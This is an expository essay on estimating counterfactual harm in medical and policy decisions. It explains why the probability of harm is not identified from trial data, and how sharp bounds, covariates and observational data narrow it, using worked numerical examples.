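# Estimating counterfactual harm when the causal model is not identified

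## The quantity a harm-averse agent needs and why data do not fix it

Counterfactual harm is the loss an action causes a person, compared with how that person would have fared under another action. In this sense, a drug harms a patient who dies after taking it but would have lived without it. Medical ethics has long held that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, and in recent years statisticians and computer scientists have tried to build that distinction into decision rules for doctors, public agencies and automated systems. But nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. A trial measures the share of patients who recover with the drug and the share who recover without it, but those two shares do not determine the fraction of patients the drug harms, however many patients take part.

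Here, an agent is whoever or whatever makes the decision, such as a physician or a program. A harm-averse agent gives harm more weight than an equal amount of benefit, so it has to quantify, or at least bound, the harm each action causes.

### Potential outcomes and the default action

Y_1 is the outcome a person would have if the agent acts, and Y_0 is the outcome the same person would have under the default action, which is the baseline for measuring harm. Statisticians call these potential outcomes because only one of them occurs. In the simplest case, each is 1 for recovery or 0 for no recovery, which gives four types of people. Some recover under both actions, some under neither, some only if the agent acts, and some only under the default. The share of the population that recovers only if the agent acts is the probability of benefit, P(B). The share that recovers only under the default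 is the probability of harm, P(H) = P(Y_1 = 0, Y_0 = 1).

Let p be the recovery rate under the action and q the recovery rate under the default. The average treatment effect (ATE) is p − q. The people who recover under the action are those who recover either way plus those who benefit, while the people who recover under the default are those who recover either way plus those whom the action harms. Subtracting gives ATE = P(B) − P(H), where P(B) and P(H) are the probabilities of benefit and harm. A drug with an ATE of zero may therefore have no effect on anyone, or it may help and harm equal numbers of people.

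In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) leave the choice of default to whoever poses the question. In their example, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have liked. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she has done him no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the natural default is that she hands the clubs over, so she harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a bystander with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated does no harm relative to not treating, whereas a doctor whose guidelines require a treatment may harm the patient by withholding it. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) criticise the whole approach and take the current standard of care as the default. Any default scores zero harm because it is compared with itself, so the zero is no evidence that the default is a good action.

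### Structural causal models

Potential outcomes express the two quantities, and a structural causal model lets us compute them. The model defines each variable as a function of its direct causes and background noise, and assigns a probability distribution to the noise. The noise values determine the values of all the variables. To compute what an action would do, we replace the action's function with a fixed value and recompute everything downstream.

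Answering a counterfactual question about a particular patient takes three steps. We infer which noise values fit what happened to the patient, change the action, and then recompute the outcome with the same noise. Holding the noise constant links Y_1 and Y_0 for that patient.

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls seeing, doing and imagining. What a symptom reveals about a disease is a question of seeing, whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question of doing, and what would have happened had one acted differently is a question of imagining. Randomised trials answer questions of doing, but harm is a question of imagining. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), answering a question at one layer requires information from that layer or a higher one. A theorem of Bareinboim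 and colleagues, restated in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), shows that for almost all structural causal models, data from the lower layers do not determine counterfactual quantities.

### From harm to a decision rule

Suppose the agent took action a in circumstances x (the patient's age, say, and medical history) and outcome y followed. Let U be the person's utility, and let 0 stand for the default action. Richens and colleagues define the harm as

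harm(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_0 = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(0, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the person might have had under the default. For each such outcome one takes the utility the person has lost by not having it, counts zero if there is no loss, and weights the result by the probability that y′ would have happened, given what did happen. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Averaging over the outcomes that might follow gives expected harm and expected benefit, which an agent can use before acting. The cut-off at zero stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss.

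When outcomes are binary, with utility 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, the only people harmed are those who fail to recover but would have recovered under the default. Expected harm is then P(H), and expected benefit is P(B). *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies P(H), under the name "harm rate", to reinforcement learning.

The relation ATE = P(B) − P(H) is a special case of an identity that Richens and colleagues prove, which states that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The proof uses the fact that max{0, u} − max{0, −u} = u for any number u. Let u be one person's utility under the action minus their utility under the default. Averaging over people then gives expected benefit minus expected harm on the left and the difference between the two expected utilities on the right.

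It follows that an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm as such. If one treatment adds the same amount to expected harm and to expected benefit as compared with another, the two have equal expected utility. Richens and colleagues change this by subtracting a penalty. Their harm-penalised utility is

V = U − λ × harm,

where λ (lambda) is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the agent is back to ordinary expected utility.

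In the binary case the rule for acting comes out in a few steps. Under the action, the expected value of V is p − λP(H). Under the default it is q, since the default does no harm relative to itself. The agent should act if p − λP(H) > q, that is, if ATE > λP(H). For positive λ this is the same as

P(H) < ATE / λ.

Replacing ATE with P(B) − P(H) and collecting terms gives the equivalent form

P(B) > (1 + λ) × P(H).

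The agent requires more than 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm. If a treatment has an ATE of 0.3, an agent with λ = 1 will accept it when P(H) is below 0.3, and an agent with λ = 10 will accept it only when P(H) is below 0.03. Richens and colleagues think fairly large values of λ suit medicine, and use 10 and 100 in a drug-dosing example.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, arrive at the same threshold by another route. They assign a gain u_g to treating someone whom the treatment saves, a loss u_l to treating someone whom it kills, and a cost c to treating anyone at all. Treatment is then worthwhile when

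u_g × ATE + (u_g − u_l) × P(H) − c > 0.

With u_g = 1, u_l = 1 + λ and c = 0, this becomes ATE − λP(H) > 0. Even without confounding, the data identify the ATE but not P(H).

Researchers disagree about whether anyone should decide this way. Dawid and Senn (2023) object in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the rule can lower the number of recoveries. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that it is at least coherent. The estimation problem is the same on either view.

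### Two treatments with one recovery rate

Richens and colleagues motivate their definition with an invented disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of that 40% recover anyway, so the recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments give 80% recovery and an ATE of 0.3. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived without it. They cite no survey of doctors for this claim, though the preference is easy to recognise.

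In their causal model, half of patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The three traits are statistically independent. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 recovers if not allergic.

A patient who dies after treatment 1 must have been resistant and not robust, and so would have died untreated. Treatment 1 therefore causes no harm. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic. Since allergy is independent of robustness, there is an even chance that the patient would have lived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.5 per death. Because 20% of patients given treatment 2 die, P(H) is 0.1.

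This means a harm-averse agent prefers treatment 1. Relative to no treatment, treatment 1 is worth 0.3 whatever the value of λ, while treatment 2 is worth 0.3 − 0.1λ. Treatment 2 is therefore worse than treatment 1 for every positive λ, and worse than no treatment when λ exceeds 3. Ordinary risk aversion, which penalises variable outcomes, does not favour either treatment, because both have the same distribution of outcomes.

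The figure of 0.1 rests on an assumption that is easy to read past, namely that allergy and robustness are independent. Nothing in the description of treatment 2 requires it. Perhaps the gene that makes patients robust also protects them from the allergy, or perhaps it causes the allergy. The recovery rates stay at 50% and 80% in every case:

| Allergy to treatment 2 | P(H) | P(B) | Treating beats not treating when |
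|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs only in patients who are not robust | 0 | 0.3 | always |
| Is independent of robustness | 0.1 | 0.4 | λ < 3 |
| Occurs only in robust patients | 0.2 | 0.5 | λ < 1.5 |

Even someone who knows that treatment 2 kills one patient in five does not know how many it harms, because some of those patients might have died anyway. Someone with only the trial results knows even less. The figure of zero harm for treatment 1 depends on the verbal statement that it leaves the uncured 40% as they were, and recovery counts cannot confirm this.

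### One free number

A two-by-two table of the four types makes the gap plain. Write h for P(H). A trial fixes the totals in the margins, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Y_0 = 1 | Y_0 = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_1 = 1 | q − h | p − q + h | p |
| Y_1 = 0 | h | 1 − p − h | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

Given the margins, one free number, h, determines all four interior cells. Raising h by 0.01 changes every other cell by 0.01 and leaves the margins unchanged. Each permissible value of h gives a coupling, a way of pairing the two outcomes within persons that agrees with the recovery rates. Dawid and Senn use the same table with different symbols and call h a slack variable. The only limit on h is that no cell may be negative. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, h must therefore lie between 0 and 0.2, the two extremes of the allergy example.

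*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which 10% of patients die in each of the treatment and control arms. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save 10% of the population and kill another 10%. If it also relieved pain, everyone could safely take it in the first case, but in the second, only those in desperate pain might think it worth the risk. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a similar example from outside medicine, an online experiment in which half of users click whether they see the old page or the new one. The new page may have changed nobody's behavior, or it may have led half of all users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

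The free number drops out of the decision only at λ = 0, where the rule reduces to ATE > 0. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that other ways of penalising harm do not avoid the problem. A quantity is identifiable if all joint distributions that would produce the same observable data give it the same value. Without confounding, the difference in expected loss between any two policies is identifiable if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome, plus a part that does not depend on the decision. Extra weight on harm breaks this condition because harm depends on Y_1 and Y_0 jointly. Koch and Imai also prove that when only two actions are available, every additive loss ranks policies exactly as some ordinary loss on realised outcomes would. With two actions and no further assumptions,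 then, an agent cannot use trial data to evaluate an objective that penalises harm as such.

The exceptions are narrow. Kallus proves that the data identify P(H) only if, within almost every group of people with the same recorded characteristics, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the two actions. For example, if a disease kills every untreated patient, then q = 0 and no treatment can harm anyone in this sense, because nobody would have recovered under the default.

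Richens and colleagues prove that an agent cannot, in general, avoid counterfactuals by using a score that depends only on actions and realised outcomes, provided there are at least two actions besides the default and the utilities the actions can yield overlap. Such a score does work in the example as given, where the agent can penalise a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1. The core of the proof uses the number that the data leave free to construct two worlds with identical recovery rates. The first of two equally effective actions does more harm in one world, and the second does more harm in the other. The score ranks the two actions the same way in both worlds, so it permits the more harmful action in one of them.

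Even a harm-averse agent cannot rank the options reliably if it has only the recovery rates. Its harm-penalised utility would give the right ranking in each world, but the agent cannot tell which world it is in, so it lacks a number it needs to calculate that utility.

### Confounding and sampling error are different problems

Two more familiar problems, confounding and sampling error, can look like this one. Confounding arises when the people who take a treatment differ from those who do not in ways that affect recovery. If sicker patients tend to choose the drug, the recovery rate among drug-takers understates p. Randomizing treatment removes this bias because the assignment is independent of Y_1 and Y_0, so each arm's recovery rate is an unbiased estimate of p or q. Sampling error comes from studying a limited number of people. A trial with a hundred patients in each arm may well estimate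 p as 0.75 when it is really 0.8, but a trial with a million in each arm will not be that far off.

Neither remedy determines the joint probabilities inside the table. Kallus treats the three problems separately. He assumes there is no confounding, handles sampling error as its own layer of uncertainty, and calls a quantity unidentifiable when even infinite data would not determine it. A perfect trial of unlimited size would give p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 exactly, but P(H) could still be anything from 0 to 0.2. Giving each patient both treatments in turn does not fully solve this, because the patient has changed somewhat by the second course, and when the outcome is death there may be no second course. Narrowing the range requires a different kind of data or an assumption about how Y_1 and Y_0 are related.

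### An exact value or a bound

The threshold rule compares P(H) with ATE/λ, and a trial gives the ATE, so the agent only needs to know whether P(H) is above or below that threshold. It can justify acting with an upper bound on P(H) that is below ATE/λ, or refusing with a lower bound that is above it. Richens and colleagues note that an agent without a causal model can use the upper bound in place of the unknown harm and still be sure of never accepting a worse trade than its λ allows.

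In the earlier trial, with recovery rates of 80% and 50%, P(H) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If λ is 1, the threshold is 0.3, so the agent should treat whatever the exact value of P(H). If λ is 3, the threshold is 0.1, and the trial does not determine whether the agent should treat. However large λ is, the trial alone cannot justify refusing treatment, because P(H) could be zero.

To rank several treatments, an agent must do more than compare each with the default. It must know which has the largest value of ATE − λP(H), and the possible ranges of harm may overlap. In the example, treatments 1 and 2 have the same ATE, and recovery rates alone show only that the P(H) of each is between 0 and 0.2. A trial that included both would therefore give a harm-averse doctor no reason to prefer treatment 1, because that preference depends entirely on the description of how each treatment works.

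## Bounding the probability of harm with a randomised trial

Once a trial has fixed p and q, the four cells of the two-by-two table are h, q − h, p − q + h and 1 − p − h. None of them can be negative, so h, the share harmed, must be at least 0, at most q, at least q − p and at most 1 − p. Together these limits give

max(0, q − p) ≤ P(H) ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

For any h in this range, the four cells are non-negative and add up to 1, so they describe a population that could exist, and a perfect trial in that population would produce exactly the recovery rates p and q. No analysis of these two rates alone can therefore narrow the range, and statisticians call such bounds sharp. Adding the ATE to both ends gives the range for benefit, from max(0, p − q) to min(p, 1 − q).

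Counting people gives the same bounds. The people the action harms are the overlap between those who would recover under the default (a share q) and those who would not recover under the action (a share 1 − p). The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller group. If the two shares add up to more than 1, the groups must overlap by at least the excess, which is q + (1 − p) − 1 = q − p.

The underlying inequality goes back to Maurice Fréchet in 1935. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, credit Gadbury and colleagues with applying it in 2004 to harm in trials. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, trace the matching bounds on benefit to a 1999 paper by Judea Pearl.

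### The trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%

Most of this literature uses the same hypothetical trial. Mueller and Pearl imagine a drug for a deadly disease, with 1,000 patients in each arm. The treated arm has 490 survivors and the untreated arm has 210, so p = 0.49, q = 0.21 and the ATE is 0.28. By the bounds, P(H) lies between 0 and min(0.21, 0.51) = 0.21, and P(B) lies between 0.28 and 0.49.

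At the lower bound on the probability of harm, the drug saves 28% of patients and harms nobody. At the upper bound, it kills every patient who would have survived without it, and every patient who survives on it would have died without it.

For λ = 2, the threshold ATE/λ is 0.14. This lies within the bounds on the probability of harm, so the trial does not determine whether treatment is justified. Watson and Beckers calculate that the trial alone justifies treatment only for λ up to 1.33, which is the ATE divided by the upper bound.

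A little algebra turns this into a rule of thumb. The upper bound is the smaller of q and 1 − p, so it falls below ATE/λ exactly when at least one of these holds:

p / q > 1 + λ, or (1 − q) / (1 − p) > 1 + λ.

The treatment must multiply the recovery rate by more than 1 + λ or divide the failure rate by more than 1 + λ. The drug above multiplies survival by 2.33 and divides deaths by only 1.55, so it meets the condition only if λ is below about 1.33. At λ = 10, a treatment would need to improve one of the two rates more than elevenfold. Few treatments do, so the two recovery rates will rarely be enough for strongly harm-averse agents to decide whether to treat.

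For the two treatments that Richens and colleagues use to motivate their definition, the formula gives the same upper bound for both, min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2. An agent can guarantee a harm–benefit ratio without a causal model by using this upper bound in place of the unknown harm. It then values each treatment at 0.3 − 0.2λ relative to not treating. Once λ passes 1.5, it refuses both, including treatment 1, which is harmless in Richens and colleagues' causal model.

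### When the range closes to a point

The width of the range, the upper bound minus the lower, is the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, which is the frequency of the rarest outcome in either arm. The range is widest, from 0 to 0.5, when the two outcomes are equally common in each arm, as in the online experiment where half of users click on either page. If 90% survive in both arms, the range is 0 to 0.1.

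The range therefore shrinks to a single value only if one of the four numbers is zero, meaning that everyone in one of the arms has the same outcome. If nobody recovers under the default, or everybody recovers under the action, P(H) is 0. If nobody recovers under the action, P(H) equals q, since the action harms everyone who would have recovered without it. If everybody recovers under the default, P(H) is 1 − p. Dawid and Senn call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs", and Mueller and Pearl call the conditions that force harm to zero pathological. These descriptions seem right, since a doctor who knows for certain what will happen under one of the options seldom needs a trial of this kind.

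Near-certainty is much more common but less helpful. Suppose 99% of patients recover with a drug and 98% without it. The drug can harm at most 1% of patients, but the ATE is also 1%, so the trial justifies treatment only for λ below 1. The agent's decision depends on the size of the range of possible harm compared with the average gain.

We can infer even less from the trial about a single patient. In *Individual Treatment Effect*, Zhang and Richardson (2025) consider the difference Y_1 − Y_0 for one person, which is 1 if the treatment helps, −1 if it hurts and 0 if it changes nothing. They seek a set of values guaranteed to contain this difference for at least 95% of people, whatever the coupling. If the recovery rates in both arms are between 5% and 95%, the only interval that qualifies is the whole range from −1 to 1, because the share hurt and the share helped could each exceed 5%. The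 trial's recovery rates of 49% and 21% are well within those limits.

### Adding recorded characteristics

Most trials record more than the outcome. They also record age, blood tests, earlier illnesses and the like, which statisticians call covariates. Kallus works out what these add. He calls P(H) the "fraction negatively affected" by a change from one treatment to another (Liang and Wu call it the treatment harm rate), and he bounds it by applying the two-by-two argument within each group of people who share the same covariates. Write p(x) and q(x) for the recovery rates in group x. Then

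average of max(0, q(x) − p(x)) ≤ P(H) ≤ average of min(q(x), 1 − p(x)),

where each average runs over the groups in proportion to their size.

P(H) for the population is the average of the groups' harm rates, and each rate lies within its own bounds, so averaging the group bounds gives valid bounds on P(H). These bounds are also sharp, because the coupling in one group does not constrain the coupling in another. All groups could therefore be at their upper limits at once, or all at their lower limits, and Kallus gives explicit couplings that achieve this. Mixing the two extremes yields every value in between.

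To see the effect, split the patients of the 49% and 21% trial into two equal groups:

| | p | q | ATE | Lower bound on harm | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Average of the two groups | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| Trial without the groups | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.21 |

The trial is the same and so are the overall recovery rates, but the range has shrunk from 0–0.21 to 0.045–0.085.

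Among 1,000 people, 500 in each group, 210 would survive without treatment, 150 in group A and 60 in group B. With treatment 510 would die, 25 in group A and 485 in group B. The drug harms those who would survive without it but die with it. There are at most 25 such people in group A, because only 25 die on the drug, and at most 60 in group B, because only 60 would survive untreated. The drug therefore kills at most 85 people. It kills at least 45, because 60 people in group B would survive untreated and only 15 would survive on the drug. The pooled figures don't reveal this minimum because the large gain in group A outweighs the loss in group B.

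An agent with λ = 2 should now prefer treating everyone to treating nobody, because the upper bound of 0.085 on the probability of harm is below the threshold of 0.14. An agent with λ above about 6.2 can now be sure that treating everyone is worse than treating nobody, which the two pooled rates could never establish. Both agents should also consider treating only group A. This raises recovery to 53.5%, more than treating everyone does, and the probability of harm compared with treating nobody is then at most 0.025.

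### Which characteristics help

According to Dawid and Senn, covariates narrow the range only if at least one of two quantities has different signs in different groups. The first is the group's average effect, p − q. The second is p + q − 1, which is positive when recovery is common in the group and negative when it is rare.

Each quantity governs one end. The lower bound rises above its pooled value only if the treatment helps some groups on average and hurts others. The upper bound falls only if the smaller of q and 1 − p is not the same term in every group, and q is the smaller one exactly when p + q is below 1. Here are four invented ways of splitting the same trial into equal halves:

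| Characteristic | p and q in one half | p and q in the other half | Range for P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | younger: 0.70, 0.25 | older: 0.28, 0.17 | 0–0.21 |
| Severity | mild: 0.90, 0.40 | severe: 0.08, 0.02 | 0–0.06 |
| Genetic variant | carriers: 0.80, 0.10 | non-carriers: 0.18, 0.32 | 0.07–0.21 |
| Group A or B, as above | A: 0.95, 0.30 | B: 0.03, 0.12 | 0.045–0.085 |

Splitting patients by age tightens neither bound, even though the drug works four times as well in the young as in the old. The lower bound stays the same because the drug helps both age groups, and the upper bound stays the same because recovery is the less common outcome in both groups with the two arms combined. Severity cuts the upper bound by more than two thirds because it predicts who recovers, although the drug helps both mild and severe cases. The genetic variant raises the lower bound because non-carriers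 do worse on the drug than without it. A trialist who wants to show that a treatment does little harm should therefore record good predictors of the outcome, while one who suspects harm should look for a patient characteristic that reverses the treatment's effect.

The lower bound on the probability of harm is positive only when some recorded group has a lower recovery rate under the action than under the default. An ordinary subgroup analysis would also reveal this, so the harm calculation mainly adds an upper bound to what that analysis provides.

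Liang and Wu show that, however many characteristics the trial records, sorting people into two groups by the sign of the effect gives the best possible lower bound on the probability of harm, and sorting them by whether p + q exceeds 1 gives the best possible upper bound. Combining the two sorts makes at most four groups, which attain both bounds. Splitting these groups further never widens the population's range. In practice, nobody knows in advance which group each person belongs to, so the analyst has to predict it from data.

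With covariates, the width of the range is the frequency of the rarest outcome in either arm, averaged over groups. For groups A and B, that is the average of 0.05 and 0.03, or 0.04. The width is zero only when, in every group, everyone in at least one arm has the same outcome. In a simulation by Kallus, the range shrinks from 0–0.5 towards the single value 0.25 as seven covariates predict the outcome more and more strongly.

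A person's natural choice, the treatment they would choose if left alone, also counts as a covariate, even though it is not a medical measurement. It may reflect aspects of their health that nobody recorded, but trials seldom record the choice.

### What covariates achieve in practice

Liang and Wu test the method on two simulated populations in which 40% recover with treatment and 20% without. These recovery rates alone allow a harm rate anywhere between 0 and about 20%, but the true rate is 0.1% in the first population and 19.7% in the second. With ten covariates, 500 patients and a random forest (a standard machine-learning method) to sort people into groups, they estimate ranges that average 0.1% to 5.3% in the first population and 16.7% to 20.4% in the second. Good covariates can thus distinguish two treatments with the same recovery rates.

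Real covariates tend to be weaker. Liang and Wu also analyse ACTG 175, a randomised trial in people with HIV, and compare a combination of two drugs, zidovudine and zalcitabine, with zidovudine alone. They count a patient as a success if the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, had risen after about 20 weeks. The combination raises the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. Without covariates, P(H) lies between 0 and 0.436. With covariates, the random forest gives bounds of 0.004 and 0.318, and the other classifiers they try give upper bounds between 0.317 and 0.358. The lower bound is too close to zero to be distinguished from it, given sampling error. Dividing the ATE by the upper bound of 0.318 gives 0.37, so even with covariates, the trial justifies giving everyone the combination only if the agent weighs harm less than 1.37 times as heavily as benefit.

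Kallus gets a more definite result from a French experiment that compared how many unemployed people found a job within six months under standard benefits, counselling by a public agency and counselling by private firms. Moving people from private to public counselling has a slightly positive average effect, so a ministry might well do it to save money. The lower bound on the probability of harm is zero without covariates, but with them both the bound and the lower end of its confidence interval are above zero. Some people would therefore fail to find a job that they would have found under private counselling. Kallus reaches the same conclusion about moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. He admits that the covariates in this experiment are not very informative, and the upper bounds remain loose.

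### The population's harm rate and the patient's

The averaged range of 0.045 to 0.085 applies to the whole population, or to a patient drawn from it whose group is unknown. For a patient known to be in group A, the range is 0 to 0.05. For a patient known to be in group B, it is 0.09 to 0.12, which does not overlap with the population's range.

Dawid and Senn point out that, oddly, the trial's group records can change a harm-averse doctor's decision about a patient whose group is unknown. With λ = 2, the records of other people's groups change the decision from undecided to "treat", even though nobody has learned anything new about the patient. The records don't help a doctor who only wants to maximise the chance of recovery, because the relevant recovery rates are still 49% and 21%.

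Knowing a patient's group can also make the treatment decision less clear. For example, a doctor with λ = 1 who does not know the patient's age should treat, because the upper bound on harm, 0.21, is below the ATE of 0.28. If the patient turns out to be older, the ATE falls to 0.11 and harm may be as high as 0.17, so the bounds no longer settle the decision. Liang and Wu's result that finer groups never widen the range applies to the population's harm rate, but not to each group separately.

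Even within a group, the bounds do not show which people are harmed. In group B the drug harms between 9% and 12% of people and helps between 0 and 3%, but no recorded characteristic distinguishes those harmed from the rest. Kallus regards this as unavoidable because it has the same cause as the uncertainty about P(H). He suggests starting by describing how people in groups where the average effect is zero or negative differ from everyone else.

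These bounds assume that the patient resembles the people in the trial, which Dawid and Senn consider highly implausible. They cite TARGET, a study of osteoarthritis patients in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed at the outset, and so did the outcomes of those on lumiracoxib. Dawid and Senn think that the sign of an average effect may still carry over from a trial to a clinic, even if its exact size does not. Bounds on harm carry over less reliably, because they depend on the recovery rates themselves as well as the difference between them. With an ATE of 0.28, the maximum probability of harm is 0.10 if the rates are 90% and 62%, but 0.36 if they are 64% and 36%.

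## Narrowing the bounds with observational data

People often know things about their own health that researchers don't record. A patient who has reacted badly to similar drugs may refuse a new one, and a patient who feels the disease getting worse may insist on it. Randomisation overrides these choices, so a trial loses the information they would have provided. In an observational study, people choose their own treatment, and researchers record the choice and the outcome. Confounding makes such a study unreliable for estimating p and q, but combining it with a trial in the same population can narrow the bounds on P(H), occasionally to a single value.

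Mueller and Pearl illustrate this with an extreme case. In their trial, 10% of patients die in each arm, so P(H) could be anything from 0 to 0.1. Suppose a survey of the same population finds no deaths among people who chose the drug or among people who avoided it. The 10% who die on the drug in the trial must then be people who would have avoided it, and they would have survived without it. So the drug kills 10% of the population and, since the ATE is zero, saves another 10%.

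Now suppose the survey finds that everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived. This fits the trial only if exactly 10% chose the drug. The drug can't have saved anyone, because those who chose it died and the rest survived without it. Since the ATE is zero, the drug harmed as many people as it saved, so it harmed nobody.

### Recovery rates of choosers and non-choosers

A person's natural choice is the treatment they would take if left alone. Choosers are people whose natural choice is the action, and non-choosers are people whose natural choice is the default. Trials seldom record whether a participant is a chooser, but observational studies do, because their participants take the treatment they choose.

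Let a₁ be the share of people in the observational study who took the action and recovered, and a₀ the share who took it and did not recover. Let d₁ and d₀ be the corresponding shares for the default. The four shares add up to 1.

The observational study gives the choosers' recovery under the action and the non-choosers' recovery under the default. Subtracting these from the trial's overall recovery rates gives the other two figures. A share q of the population would recover under the default, and non-choosers account for d₁ of it, so choosers account for the remaining q − d₁. Likewise, p − a₁ of the population are non-choosers who would recover under the action.

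| | Share of population | Recover under the action | Recover under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | a₁ + a₀ | a₁ | q − d₁ |
| Non-choosers | d₁ + d₀ | p − a₁ | d₁ |
| Everyone | 1 | p | q |

All entries are shares of the whole population. Dividing a row by its first entry gives that group's recovery rates. Dawid and Senn prove this result as a theorem, although they reject how Mueller and Pearl use it. Sakaguchi (2025), in *The Identification Power of Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, proves that for harm and similar quantities the two studies together contribute exactly this information. Within each group, the dependence between Y_1 and Y_0 remains as unrestricted as it was in the trial.

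The table also provides a check on whether the two studies can describe the same population. No entry may be negative or larger than its group, so the data must satisfy

a₁ ≤ p ≤ 1 − a₀ and d₁ ≤ q ≤ 1 − d₀.

If 55% of the people in a survey took the drug and recovered, then at least 55% of that population would recover if everyone took it. A trial showing 49% cannot have sampled the same population under the same conditions. A discrepancy too large to be due to chance or bias in the data is, as Dawid and Senn say, evidence that one of the assumptions behind combining the two datasets is false. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the assumptions are true.

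### The Tian–Pearl bounds

With both recovery rates known in each group, the trial formula applies to each group separately. Write r = a₁ + d₁ for the recovery rate when people choose for themselves. Among choosers, the people harmed make up at least max(0, q − r) and at most min(q − d₁, a₀) of the whole population. Among non-choosers, they make up at least max(0, r − p) and at most min(d₁, 1 − p − a₀). Adding the two groups gives

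max(0, q − r) + max(0, r − p) ≤ P(H) ≤ min(q − d₁, a₀) + min(d₁, 1 − p − a₀).

These are averages of the two groups' own bounds, weighted by the size of each group. Working through the possible cases turns them into the form that Mueller and Pearl use:

max(0, q − p, q − r, r − p) ≤ P(H) ≤ min(q, 1 − p, a₀ + d₁, q − p + a₁ + d₀).

The result comes from *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000), which states it for benefit and derives it differently. Tian and Pearl sort people into eight types by their natural choice, Y_1 and Y_0. Each study fixes some sums of the population shares of these types. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, finds the largest and smallest values the quantity of interest can take. The bounds are sharp because the search covers every population consistent with both studies.

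P(H) cannot exceed a₀ + d₁, because anyone whom the action harms either took it in the observational study and failed to recover, or avoided it and recovered. This limit needs no trial. The term r − p is the recovery rate when people choose for themselves minus the rate when everyone takes the action. It is a lower bound on P(H) because anyone who recovers only in the first case would choose the default, recover on it, and fail to recover under the action, so the action harms them. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, generalise this argument, showing that the recovery rate under any rule for assigning treatment, minus the rate when everyone takes the action, is a lower bound on P(H). A trial gives the recovery rate for the rule "nobody takes the action", and an observational study adds the rate for whatever rule people followed when left to choose.

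The lower bound improves only if r is higher than both p and q or lower than both, meaning that people left to choose for themselves do better than under either uniform policy or worse than under either.

If natural choice is unrelated to outcomes, both groups have the same recovery rates, p and q, and averaging their bounds returns the trial's bounds. Sakaguchi proves this result in general. An observational study is therefore useful here because of confounding, which makes it unreliable as a measure of the average effect. Confounding isn't always enough, because, as with any other covariate, the upper bound falls only if p + q − 1, calculated from each group's own rates, has different signs in the two groups.

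### The 49% and 21% trial with a survey added

Watson and Beckers keep the familiar trial, with p = 0.49 and q = 0.21, and add an invented observational study of the same population. In it, 28% of people took the drug and recovered, 42% took it and did not recover, 14% recovered without it, and 16% neither took it nor recovered.

The data pass the check, since 0.28 ≤ 0.49 ≤ 0.58 and 0.14 ≤ 0.21 ≤ 0.84. Of the 21% who would recover without the drug, 14 percentage points are non-choosers, so the other 7 are choosers. Of the 49% who would recover on it, 28 points are choosers, so the other 21 are non-choosers.

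| | Share | Recovery on the drug | Recovery without it | Range for harm within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0–0.10 |
| Non-choosers | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0–0.30 |
| Everyone | 1 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0–0.16 |

As the table shows, the people who choose the drug are much sicker, and only one in ten of them would recover without it. The drug therefore looks harmful in the survey alone, where 40% of those who took it recovered, compared with 47% of those who did not.

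The upper bound on P(H) is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16, down from 0.21. The lower bound stays at zero because the drug helps both groups on average. An agent can now justify treating everyone for λ up to 1.75, compared with 1.33 with the trial data alone. At λ = 2 the bounds still don't settle the decision, but an additional assumption that Watson and Beckers call stochastic monotonicity would.

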